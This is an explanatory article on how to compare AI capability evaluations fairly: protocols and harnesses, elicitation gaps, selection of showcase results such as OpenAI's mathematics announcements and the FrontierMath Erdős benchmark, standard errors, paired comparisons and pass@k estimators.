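# Comparing AI systems when the evidence is selected, uneven or obtained with different effort

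## What a capability score measures and when two scores can be compared

AI capability evaluation means testing AI systems to find out which tasks they can do and how often they succeed. Developers publish results when they release a product, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own tests. Buyers, regulators and forecasters use these results to compare systems, but much of the evidence comes from people who weren't trying to make a comparison. For example, one developer might show its system's best output while another reports an average over hundreds of tasks. One team might spend months tuning a system before reporting a result, while another spends an afternoon testing with the default settings. Whether such results can support a comparison depends first on what a score measures.

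### From a task to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. A grader (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the trial succeeded. In the guide's example, an agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) finishes by reporting that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. In the simplest case, the score is the share of trials that pass.

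Models produce text by picking each next piece at random from a range of likely ones, so the same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. The system therefore has some probability of passing each task, and a benchmark run samples outcomes from those probabilities.

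A harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software that feeds the model its task, gives it tools and manages its memory. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of ten governmental members, defines the protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". It covers everything about the test apart from the model, including the harness, the prompts, the number of attempts, any feedback between attempts, and the marking rule. The company that hosts the model is also part of the protocol because, according to the guide, different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The budget is the amount of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), time or money that the system may use on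 one task. It is part of the protocol too, but it deserves its own symbol because evaluators so often vary it separately.

With those terms, the quantity behind a score is an expected success rate:

$$S(m, T, P, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(m, P, B)$$

Here *m* is the model, *T* the set of *n* tasks, *P* the protocol, *B* the budget, and *p<sub>i</sub>* the probability that the model solves task *i* in one attempt under that protocol and budget. A published score estimates *S* for one choice of model, tasks, protocol and budget. Changing the protocol changes the quantity being estimated, even if the model and the tasks stay the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a theoretical example in which a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies across questions, spread evenly between one third and one. At the ordinary temperature, the model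 averages 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, which is right on three quarters of the questions, so changing the temperature alone raises the score by eight points to 75%.

Harnesses can matter more than that, and they can change the order of models as well as their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 runs on nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. For each benchmark it estimated a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the systems or models being ranked. The coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models across harnesses. A leaderboard can thus be a good guide to which complete system to install but a poor guide to which model is better.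 Most of these benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap between the two ranges is large.

A system may be more capable than its score shows. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, in which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The framework distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Elicitation is the effort to turn competence into performance through better prompts, tools, software, a larger budget or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced.

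A genuine success shows that a system can do the task at least sometimes, whereas a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, the prompt was unclear or the test is faulty. Anthropic's guide advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task. The guide also describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find the customer a better solution, but failed the test as written.

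### Typical, best and reliable performance

A capability score can measure how well a system typically performs, how well it performs at its best, or how reliable it is, and the same system can score differently on each. Suppose two systems both solve 75% of tasks in a single attempt. System X always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, while System Y has an independent 75% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With three attempts at each task and credit for any success (a measure called pass@3), X still scores 75% but Y scores 98%. If all three attempts must succeed, X again scores 75% but Y scores 42%. Y is therefore better at its best but much less reliable, and the single-attempt average shows neither difference.

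In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure part of this difference as outcome consistency, which is (2*p* − 1)² for a task with success rate *p*, averaged over tasks. X scores 1 and Y scores 0.25. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task of two benchmarks. Outcome consistency was modest throughout. Their overall reliability score also includes robustness to rephrased instructions and how well a system's stated confidence matches its results. This score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. They used one harness per benchmark, and another harness might give a different profile. Even so, a higher average alone is not evidence that a system has become more dependable.

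Which score matters depends on who will use it. Buyers mostly want to know how a system typically performs in conditions like their own. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. If the system will run without anyone checking its work, buyers also need to know how reliable it is. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

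Someone assessing the risk of misuse needs to know the best performance a system can reach, since an attacker may put in weeks of effort and needs only one success. An average score under default settings would understate that risk. A forecaster often wants the best reachable performance too, because users keep improving prompts and software after a release. But forecasters most need scores that measure the same quantity for old and new systems, because a series that begins with default settings and ends with carefully tuned ones will show progress even if the models never improved.

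Two scores are comparable when they estimate the same kind of quantity on the same tasks, or on fair samples from the same pool of tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always mark answers the same way for every system, but may vary how the answers are produced if the goal is to learn what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what it could do. A like-for-like comparison runs every system under the same protocol, while a best-against-best comparison runs each system under the protocol that suits it best. Both are legitimate, and they can give different winners. Comparing a tuned score for one system with a default score for another does not meet the conditions for either type of comparison.

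### How the evidence goes wrong

Selection is the most familiar problem. Suppose company A releases a video of a working computer game that its system wrote from a one-sentence prompt. The company entered the prompt 30 times and got one game that ran. Company B reports that its system produced a working game in 40% of 200 attempts. A's video looks more impressive than B's percentage, but A's system succeeded in about 3% of its attempts.

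Evidence can also be uneven in quality even when nobody has selected the favorable results. Suppose an institute tests A on 500 support requests, using a written marking rule, and finds that it solves 62%. The only evidence for B comes from a customer who tried 20 requests, judged the answers by eye, did not record the model version, and counted 14 (70%) as solved. This is very weak evidence that B is better. Poor evidence like this mostly adds uncertainty, but it can also bias the score upward if the judge is lenient or downward if the judge is strict.

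The last distortion is unequal elicitation effort. Suppose an evaluator spends two months fitting a harness to model A, rewriting prompts and fixing tool errors, and then runs model B in the same harness. Many of B's tool calls fail because it writes them in a different format. A scores 71% and B scores 48%. Although the protocol was formally identical for both, these scores are weak evidence of which model is more capable.

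Selection usually inflates a score. If a developer runs a test many times and publishes the top result, good luck is part of what it publishes (statisticians call this the winner's curse). Low effort deflates a score. Tuning can err in the other direction as well, if the evaluator adjusts prompts on the very tasks that produce the final figure, but too little effort leaves ability hidden. For a given budget, with *S\** as the level a model would reach with good elicitation,

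$$\text{reported score} = S^{*} + \text{selection gain} - \text{elicitation gap} + \text{noise}$$

Subtracting one score from another cancels such errors only if both systems have about the same net error. Suppose A would score 70% with perfect tuning, but its developer's imperfect tuning lowered the score by 2 points and reporting the best run raised it by 4, so the published figure is 72%. B would score 74% with perfect tuning, but its only test used default settings, which lowered the score to 65%. A appears to lead by 7 points, although B is actually ahead by 4. A developer creates this combination when it tunes its own product, reports its best run and tests the rival once with default settings. The selection of runs and the rival's lack of tuning then both favour the developer's product.

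### Standard errors and paired comparison

Noise is the part of the error that statistics can handle directly. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on question *i* is *s<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the system's average score on that question and *ε<sub>i</sub>* the luck of the particular attempt. The standard error measures how far the overall average would typically move with another draw of questions and another set of attempts. When each of *n* independent tasks gets one pass-or-fail attempt and the observed success rate is *s̄*, it is

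$$SE = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$$

For a system that solves 79% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, which here gives a range of about 75.4% to 82.6%. The customer's 14 successes out of 20 have a standard error of about 10 points, so that test could not have distinguished a mediocre system from an excellent one.

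The formula is valid only if the tasks are independent. When several questions concern one text passage, a system tends to get them right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

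The right error bar also depends on the claim being made. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Miller's formula is meant for claims about generalized accuracy, so its intervals are wider than claims about benchmark accuracy require. One model can clearly outperform another on the benchmark's questions while it remains uncertain which would do better on new ones.

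For a comparison, the simplest method combines the two standard errors as √(*SE<sub>A</sub>*² + *SE<sub>B</sub>*²). That is wasteful if both systems attempted the same tasks. Suppose both solve 355 of 500 tasks, only A solves 40, only B solves 25, and neither solves the other 80. A scores 79%, B scores 76%, and the difference is 3.0 points. The simple method gives a standard error of about 2.6 points. The paired method takes the difference on each task: +1 where only A succeeds, −1 where only B does, and 0 on the remaining 435. With *a* = 40 and *b* = 25, Miller's paired formula comes, for a test of this size, to

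$$SE_{paired} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{65-0.45}}{500} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. Pairing helps because systems tend to agree on which tasks are hard, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. The 95% interval shrinks from roughly −2 to +8 points to one that runs from just below zero to a little over 6. A is probably ahead, though the result narrowly misses the usual threshold of significance. The calculation requires task-by-task results for both systems; two headline percentages are not enough.

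Even large public tests leave many small score differences unresolved. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied paired tests to public leaderboards, allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 displayed rankings did not meet this standard. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs among the top ten models also fell short. Miller calculates, under plausible assumptions, that detecting a 3-point difference to the same standard takes about 1,000 independent questions.

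Averaging over repeated attempts at each question also reduces noise, because it shrinks the variation in a model's own answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

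Standard errors don't account for selection or elicitation. A score can have a standard error of half a point and still measure the wrong quantity, because it is the best of 50 runs or because the harness broke the model's tool calls. Adding tasks doesn't help much either when the doubt is about the harness. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings on their benchmarks by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

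## Working out what a showcase example proves

A showcase example is a result that someone publishes because it is impressive, such as a video of a working game or a proof of an old conjecture. Readers cannot calculate a standard error for it because they see only one of the system's results. What it proves depends on the selection rule, which is how the publisher chose it from everything the system produced. Developers of early text and image generators, for example, often showed the best of several samples, sometimes after a second model had ranked them. In 2026 the most striking showcases have been solutions to open mathematics problems. These are useful to study because a computer can often confirm that a proof is correct, so most of the doubt is about how the developer obtained it.

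### Questions to put to a demonstration

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that evidence of AI systems solving research problems had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists the weaknesses he identified. Developers announce their successes but not their failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Readers can't tell how far human mathematicians steered the system, or how much of the solution already existed in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically run different models on the same problems. Readers can use these points as a checklist for almost any demonstration.

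What a showcase example proves depends partly on who chose the task. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, and "AI solves Erdős problem" can describe results of very different difficulty. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of the problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. He writes that many of those that AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. A few, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had resisted many attempts. A developer that picks its examples after seeing the results can also pick the most flattering label for them. It has less freedom when outsiders set the tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians had kept unpublished. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers its attempts at all ten.

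The next thing to check is how many tasks were tried and how many attempts were made. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, then its next major model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. As he implies, the missing number matters a great deal. Each solution cost at most $2,000 if OpenAI tried only those ten problems, but an average of $100,000 if it tried 500 at $2,000 each and solved only those ten.

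The amount of human help determines whose ability a demonstration shows. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* describes how Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor, used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimization theory. It took him twelve hours over three evenings, after he had spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and made no progress. Ryu caught the model's errors and steered it towards promising ideas. His result is good evidence of what an expert can do with ChatGPT, but weak evidence of what ChatGPT would do for someone who couldn't spot its mistakes. Human help also makes OpenAI's First Proof attempt harder to interpret. The rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI system, but according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's models worked alongside human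 mathematicians. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

The next question is who checked the output. When the First Proof team tested leading systems, they confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI at first believed that at least five of its own proofs were probably correct, then six, and mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six. A similar dispute arose in July 2025, when OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) reports that three former medallists graded the answers for OpenAI, and that a Google DeepMind researcher objected because they had not used the official marking guidelines. The dispute was about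 the marking, since the contest had already fixed the questions.

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, removes much of this doubt, since its checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent worked through all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then written in Lean, and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. In one of the other three, the word "density" had several possible meanings, and the proof didn't settle the problem under one of them.

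The last question is what the publisher left out. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The OpenAI researcher Sebastian Bubeck later explained that its models had found most of those solutions by searching the literature, which is useful but a different capability from solving open problems. After the August 2026 release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, so they can leave out whole tests.

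A showcase may also reflect who tried a problem first. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who noted that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Astra appeared to have an ability that these models lacked until someone tried them on the same problem. The later proofs show that the original announcement was poor evidence of a gap between the models, though the three may still not be equal, because the people who ran the later two knew which problem was worth trying and may have tried others without reporting it.

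### What one success implies about the success rate

A genuine success proves ability only under the conditions of the demonstration, with the same harness, budget and amount of human help. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof" in this sense. To estimate how often the system would succeed, readers also need to know how many attempts it took to get the example.

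Let *p* be the system's chance of success on one attempt, and suppose we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing any evidence. This uniform prior has a mean of 0.50. We then use Bayes' rule to weight each value of *p* by how probable it makes the evidence. If the developer made one attempt, said so, and succeeded, the weight is *p*, and the mean of the updated distribution is 2/3, or about 0.67.

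Now suppose the developer made *N* independent attempts and showed a success, without saying how many others there were. All the reader knows is that at least one attempt worked. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the updated mean is

$$E[p \mid \text{at least one success in } N] = \frac{\int_0^1 p\,[1-(1-p)^N]\,dp}{\int_0^1 [1-(1-p)^N]\,dp}$$

The lower integral is 1 − 1/(*N*+1), which equals *N*/(*N*+1). The upper one is 1/2 − 1/((*N*+1)(*N*+2)), which equals *N*(*N*+3)/(2(*N*+1)(*N*+2)). Dividing gives

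$$E[p \mid \text{at least one success in } N] = \frac{N+3}{2(N+2)}$$

With *N* = 1 this is 0.67 again. With *N* = 20 it is 23/44, or 0.52, hardly above the 0.50 we started with. If the developer instead reveals that exactly one of the 20 attempts succeeded, the weight becomes proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>19</sup>. The mean for *s* successes in *N* attempts is (*s*+1)/(*N*+2), so disclosing the 19 failures lowers the estimate to 2/22, or 0.09, even though the video is the same.

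The figure of 0.52 comes almost entirely from the prior, so it does not show that the system succeeds about half the time. Suppose company A makes 20 attempts and shows one success without disclosing the other results, while company B reports 8 successes in 20. The formulas give A a mean of 0.52 and B a mean of 9/22, or 0.41. Ranking A above B on those figures would reward A for withholding its results.

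Comparing two possible systems, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 5% of the time, shows the weakness of the evidence without requiring a prior. A success in a single disclosed attempt is 18 times as likely from the better system. But in 20 attempts, the better system is almost certain to succeed at least once and the worse one has a 64% chance of doing so, so at least one success is only about 1.6 times as likely from the better system.

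*N* is usually unknown, so the reader has to assign probabilities to its possible values and average the resulting estimates of *p*, giving more weight to values that make a success more likely. Suppose 1, 10 and 100 attempts seem equally plausible before the success is seen. Seeing it shifts their probabilities toward more attempts, to about 21%, 38% and 41%, and the estimate of *p* is 0.55. If the developer would have kept trying until something worked, however long it took, the demonstration would have appeared for any *p* above zero, so the estimate stays at exactly 0.50.

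The uniform prior is too generous for hard tasks, because few people would have guessed that an AI system had an even chance of solving a famous open problem. With a prior whose mean is 0.10 (density 9(1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>), one success in one disclosed attempt raises the estimate to 0.18, "at least one in 20" raises it only to 0.13, and exactly one in 20 lowers it to 0.07. The estimates depend on the prior, but under either prior an undisclosed count changes the reader's estimate only a little.

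The same formulas apply when a developer tries *N* different tasks once each and shows one that worked. Here *p* is the share of such tasks that the system would solve, and the calculation assumes the tasks are a fair sample of their kind.

### Open problems with the failures included

Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős to provide the missing data on failures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released it in September 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. A system must prove or disprove each in Lean. It gets one attempt per conjecture and works alone until it succeeds, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 (3%), and the other four models tested resolved none.

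If a showcase announcement had reported only that Astra proved problem 126, one of the 68 it tried, we would know that it proved at least one of them. With a uniform prior, that gives an estimated success rate of 0.51. The full result, 2 proved out of 68, gives 3/70, or about 0.04.

The full record also let the researchers correct their own error. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts meant to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost from the token counts and removed a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. Without the correction, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68. The correction is imperfect because Astra was shown the wrong remaining budget and may have paced its work differently as a result.

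The team then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying setups. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that this is not a benchmark score.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
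| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The table alone gives a success rate of 14 in 20, or 70%. But the team also completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. Including those lowers the rate to 14 in 192, or about 7%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved, though a headline could truthfully report that Astra disproved an Erdős conjecture for $47.

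The repeats help with the comparison between models. A margin of two successes to none in 68 is too small to be convincing, and its 95% interval includes zero under the paired method from the previous section. However, Astra succeeded in every attempt on problems 74 and 126, and all ten of those solutions cost less than $300. Its two benchmark successes are therefore unlikely to be due to luck in a single run. The other four models failed on both problems, but each had only one attempt per problem.

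A model that failed to solve a problem may still have found a correct argument and run out of money while writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that the standard library lacked. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by someone. Many of those solutions came from an OpenAI release that month, which used a different model and did not follow the benchmark's protocol. Astra's score of two in 68 was a fair measure of its performance under the stated conditions, but it was a poor guide to how long the other problems would remain open.

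### The 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised statistics on the number of problems attempted, whose absence critics had noted in August. The repository gives that number as roughly 4,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

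Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but the model's true success rate could be higher or lower. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as those that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems that don't appear. But OpenAI accepts that proofs without a Lean version may contain errors, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts only 127 solved problems with machine-checked proofs. That would be 3.2% of the problems posed, if each formal statement matches its problem.

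This showcase comes with a fuller account of its method than most. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average is for results, so it may leave out problems that produced none. If each of the 4,000 problems used the equivalent of three hours, the total would be about 32 hours per published group.

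OpenAI did not release the prompts or the list of problems that the model failed to solve. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the panel also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists cannot use. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently repeat the work or give the same 4,000 problems to a competing system. The 9.3% and Astra's 3% came from different problems, checking and budgets, so they do not show that the unreleased model is three times as capable.

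### Failures that sceptics pick

People who doubt AI systems publish selected examples too, typically a screenshot of a chatbot making an elementary mistake. The earlier arithmetic applies with successes and failures swapped. One failure in one disclosed attempt gives an estimated success rate of 0.33. If we know only that at least one of *N* attempts failed, the estimate is (*N*+1)/(2(*N*+2)), which for 20 attempts is 0.48, again almost the same as the prior. If exactly one of the 20 attempts failed, the estimate is 0.91. Someone who tries 20 times to get a bad answer from a system that answers correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

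Selective publication could have misled readers about problem 548, a famous conjecture about trees in graphs. Astra proved it in one of three attempts. Using only genuine output, a critic could have published just the two failures and given the impression that the model could not prove the conjecture, while an enthusiast could have published just the proof and hidden that most attempts failed.

A selected failure refutes a claim that the system never makes that kind of error, just as a selected success refutes a claim that it can't do the task. Such a failure can be decisive for a buyer who needs near-perfect reliability. For anyone else, a failure needs the same checks as a success, especially of the version and settings, because critics often test a free or outdated model and the setup may have caused the failure.

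### Ranking the evidence

For estimating how often a system succeeds, the kinds of evidence in this section rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| An unexplained clip | Very little; even the success may not be genuine |
| Checked results with no count of attempts, such as OpenAI's ten results in August 2026 | The success rate is above zero |
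| Partly checked results with a total but no list of failures, such as the 722 manuscripts | A rough rate on the developer's own mix of tasks |
| A developer's results on every task in a set that outsiders chose, such as OpenAI's First Proof attempt | A rate on that set, subject to doubts about help and marking |
| All results from an independent run under a published protocol, such as the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run | A rate with a standard error, and a comparison between models under that protocol |
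| A pre-registered run with a full log | The same, with assurance that nobody changed the rules after seeing the results |

Pre-registration means the evaluator publishes the tasks, budget, number of attempts and marking rule before the run begins. A full log records every attempt, including those that crashed. The order has exceptions, since a large test with careless marking can be worse than a small one that experts checked.

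When assessing the risk of misuse, the success rate may matter little, because one success is enough to show that the danger exists. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and at $300 per attempt this would cost $90,000. A single well-checked demonstration can therefore outweigh a poor average on a careful benchmark, and the developer cannot dismiss it just because it was selected.

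The attacker still has to be able to recognise a success. Lean can check a proof, and a working break-in is obvious to the person attempting it. But a recipe for a dangerous compound that is right one time in a hundred is much less useful if each test takes weeks in a laboratory. If specialists spent a week correcting the system's errors for the demonstration, the result shows a danger from attackers who have such specialists, but doesn't show what the system would do for people without them.

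## Converting results to the same number of attempts

Developers that disclose how many attempts they made may still have made different numbers. Suppose company A reports that its system solved 80% of a benchmark's tasks within ten attempts, and company B reports that its system solved 60% of the same tasks in one. A's figure is a pass@10 and B's is a pass@1, so the 20-point gap could come entirely from A's nine extra attempts. A fair comparison needs both results at the same number of attempts. Readers can convert A's result to a pass@1 with simple arithmetic if A publishes how many attempts succeeded on each task, but they often can't if A publishes only the 80%.

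### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the system's chance of solving task *i* in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the chance that they all succeed is *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*k*</sup>. Averaging over *M* tasks gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\,k}$$

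With *k* = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure how consistently agents follow rules when they deal with customers. In its tests, the leading agents of the time, such as GPT-4o, solved fewer than half of the tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% in the retail part.

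Evaluators never see *p<sub>i</sub>*. They see *c* successes in *n* attempts at a task (*n* here counts attempts, not tasks). They could make exactly *k* attempts and check whether any worked, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, note that this gives a noisy estimate. They made 200 attempts per task and used all of them to estimate pass@k for every *k* up to 100. Their estimator is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n* on record, include at least one success. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick them, and C(*n*−*c*, *k*) of those contain only failures, so

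$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Before the run, any given set of *k* attempts has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> chance of containing only failures. The expected share of sets that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and subtracting it from 1 gives the true pass@k.

For 3 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain no success. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

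The naive formula, which puts the estimate *p* = 3/10 into the definition and gives 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.832, is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so underestimating *p* lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it (this is Jensen's inequality for concave curves). If the true *p* is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832. If we repeated the ten-attempt test many times, the unbiased estimates would average 0.832 and the naive ones 0.760.

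In this one test, the naive formula would have given exactly the right answer, and the unbiased estimator would have been off by more than 8 points. But random errors like that tend to cancel when averaged over many tasks, and adding tasks doesn't remove the naive formula's bias.

The matching estimator for pass^k is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), and here the naive formula, (*c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>, is too high on average because the curve bends the other way. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, so its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and its estimated pass@8 is 100%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. That reads the estimate too literally, since one more success would have raised it to 20% and two more would have raised it to 100%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is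 16.8%. Over many ten-trial tests, the unbiased estimates would average 16.8%, while the naive ones would average 28.7%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) still gives the naive formula for pass^k.

Some tasks are marked out of 100 instead of pass or fail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the equivalent estimator for these tasks. It sorts the scores and weights each by the chance that it would be the highest of *k* picked at random. If five attempts score 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, their average is 52 and the expected best of two is 68.

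More attempts at the same tasks remove only part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average success rate into two parts:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{n}\right)$$

Here *τ*² is the variance of the success rates across tasks, and the second term comes from chance variation between attempts at the same task. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third as much. Unlimited attempts at the same tasks would remove only the second term and leave a standard error of about 0.065. The *τ*² term drops out for claims about benchmark accuracy, because they concern only those 20 tasks.

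### What a published pass@k leaves open

Company A's pass@10 of 80% is compatible with any pass@1 from about 15% to 80%. The upper limit holds because (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is never larger than 1 − *p*, so 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is never smaller than *p*. This is true for every task, and therefore for the average, so pass@1 cannot exceed pass@k. The two are equal if the system always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

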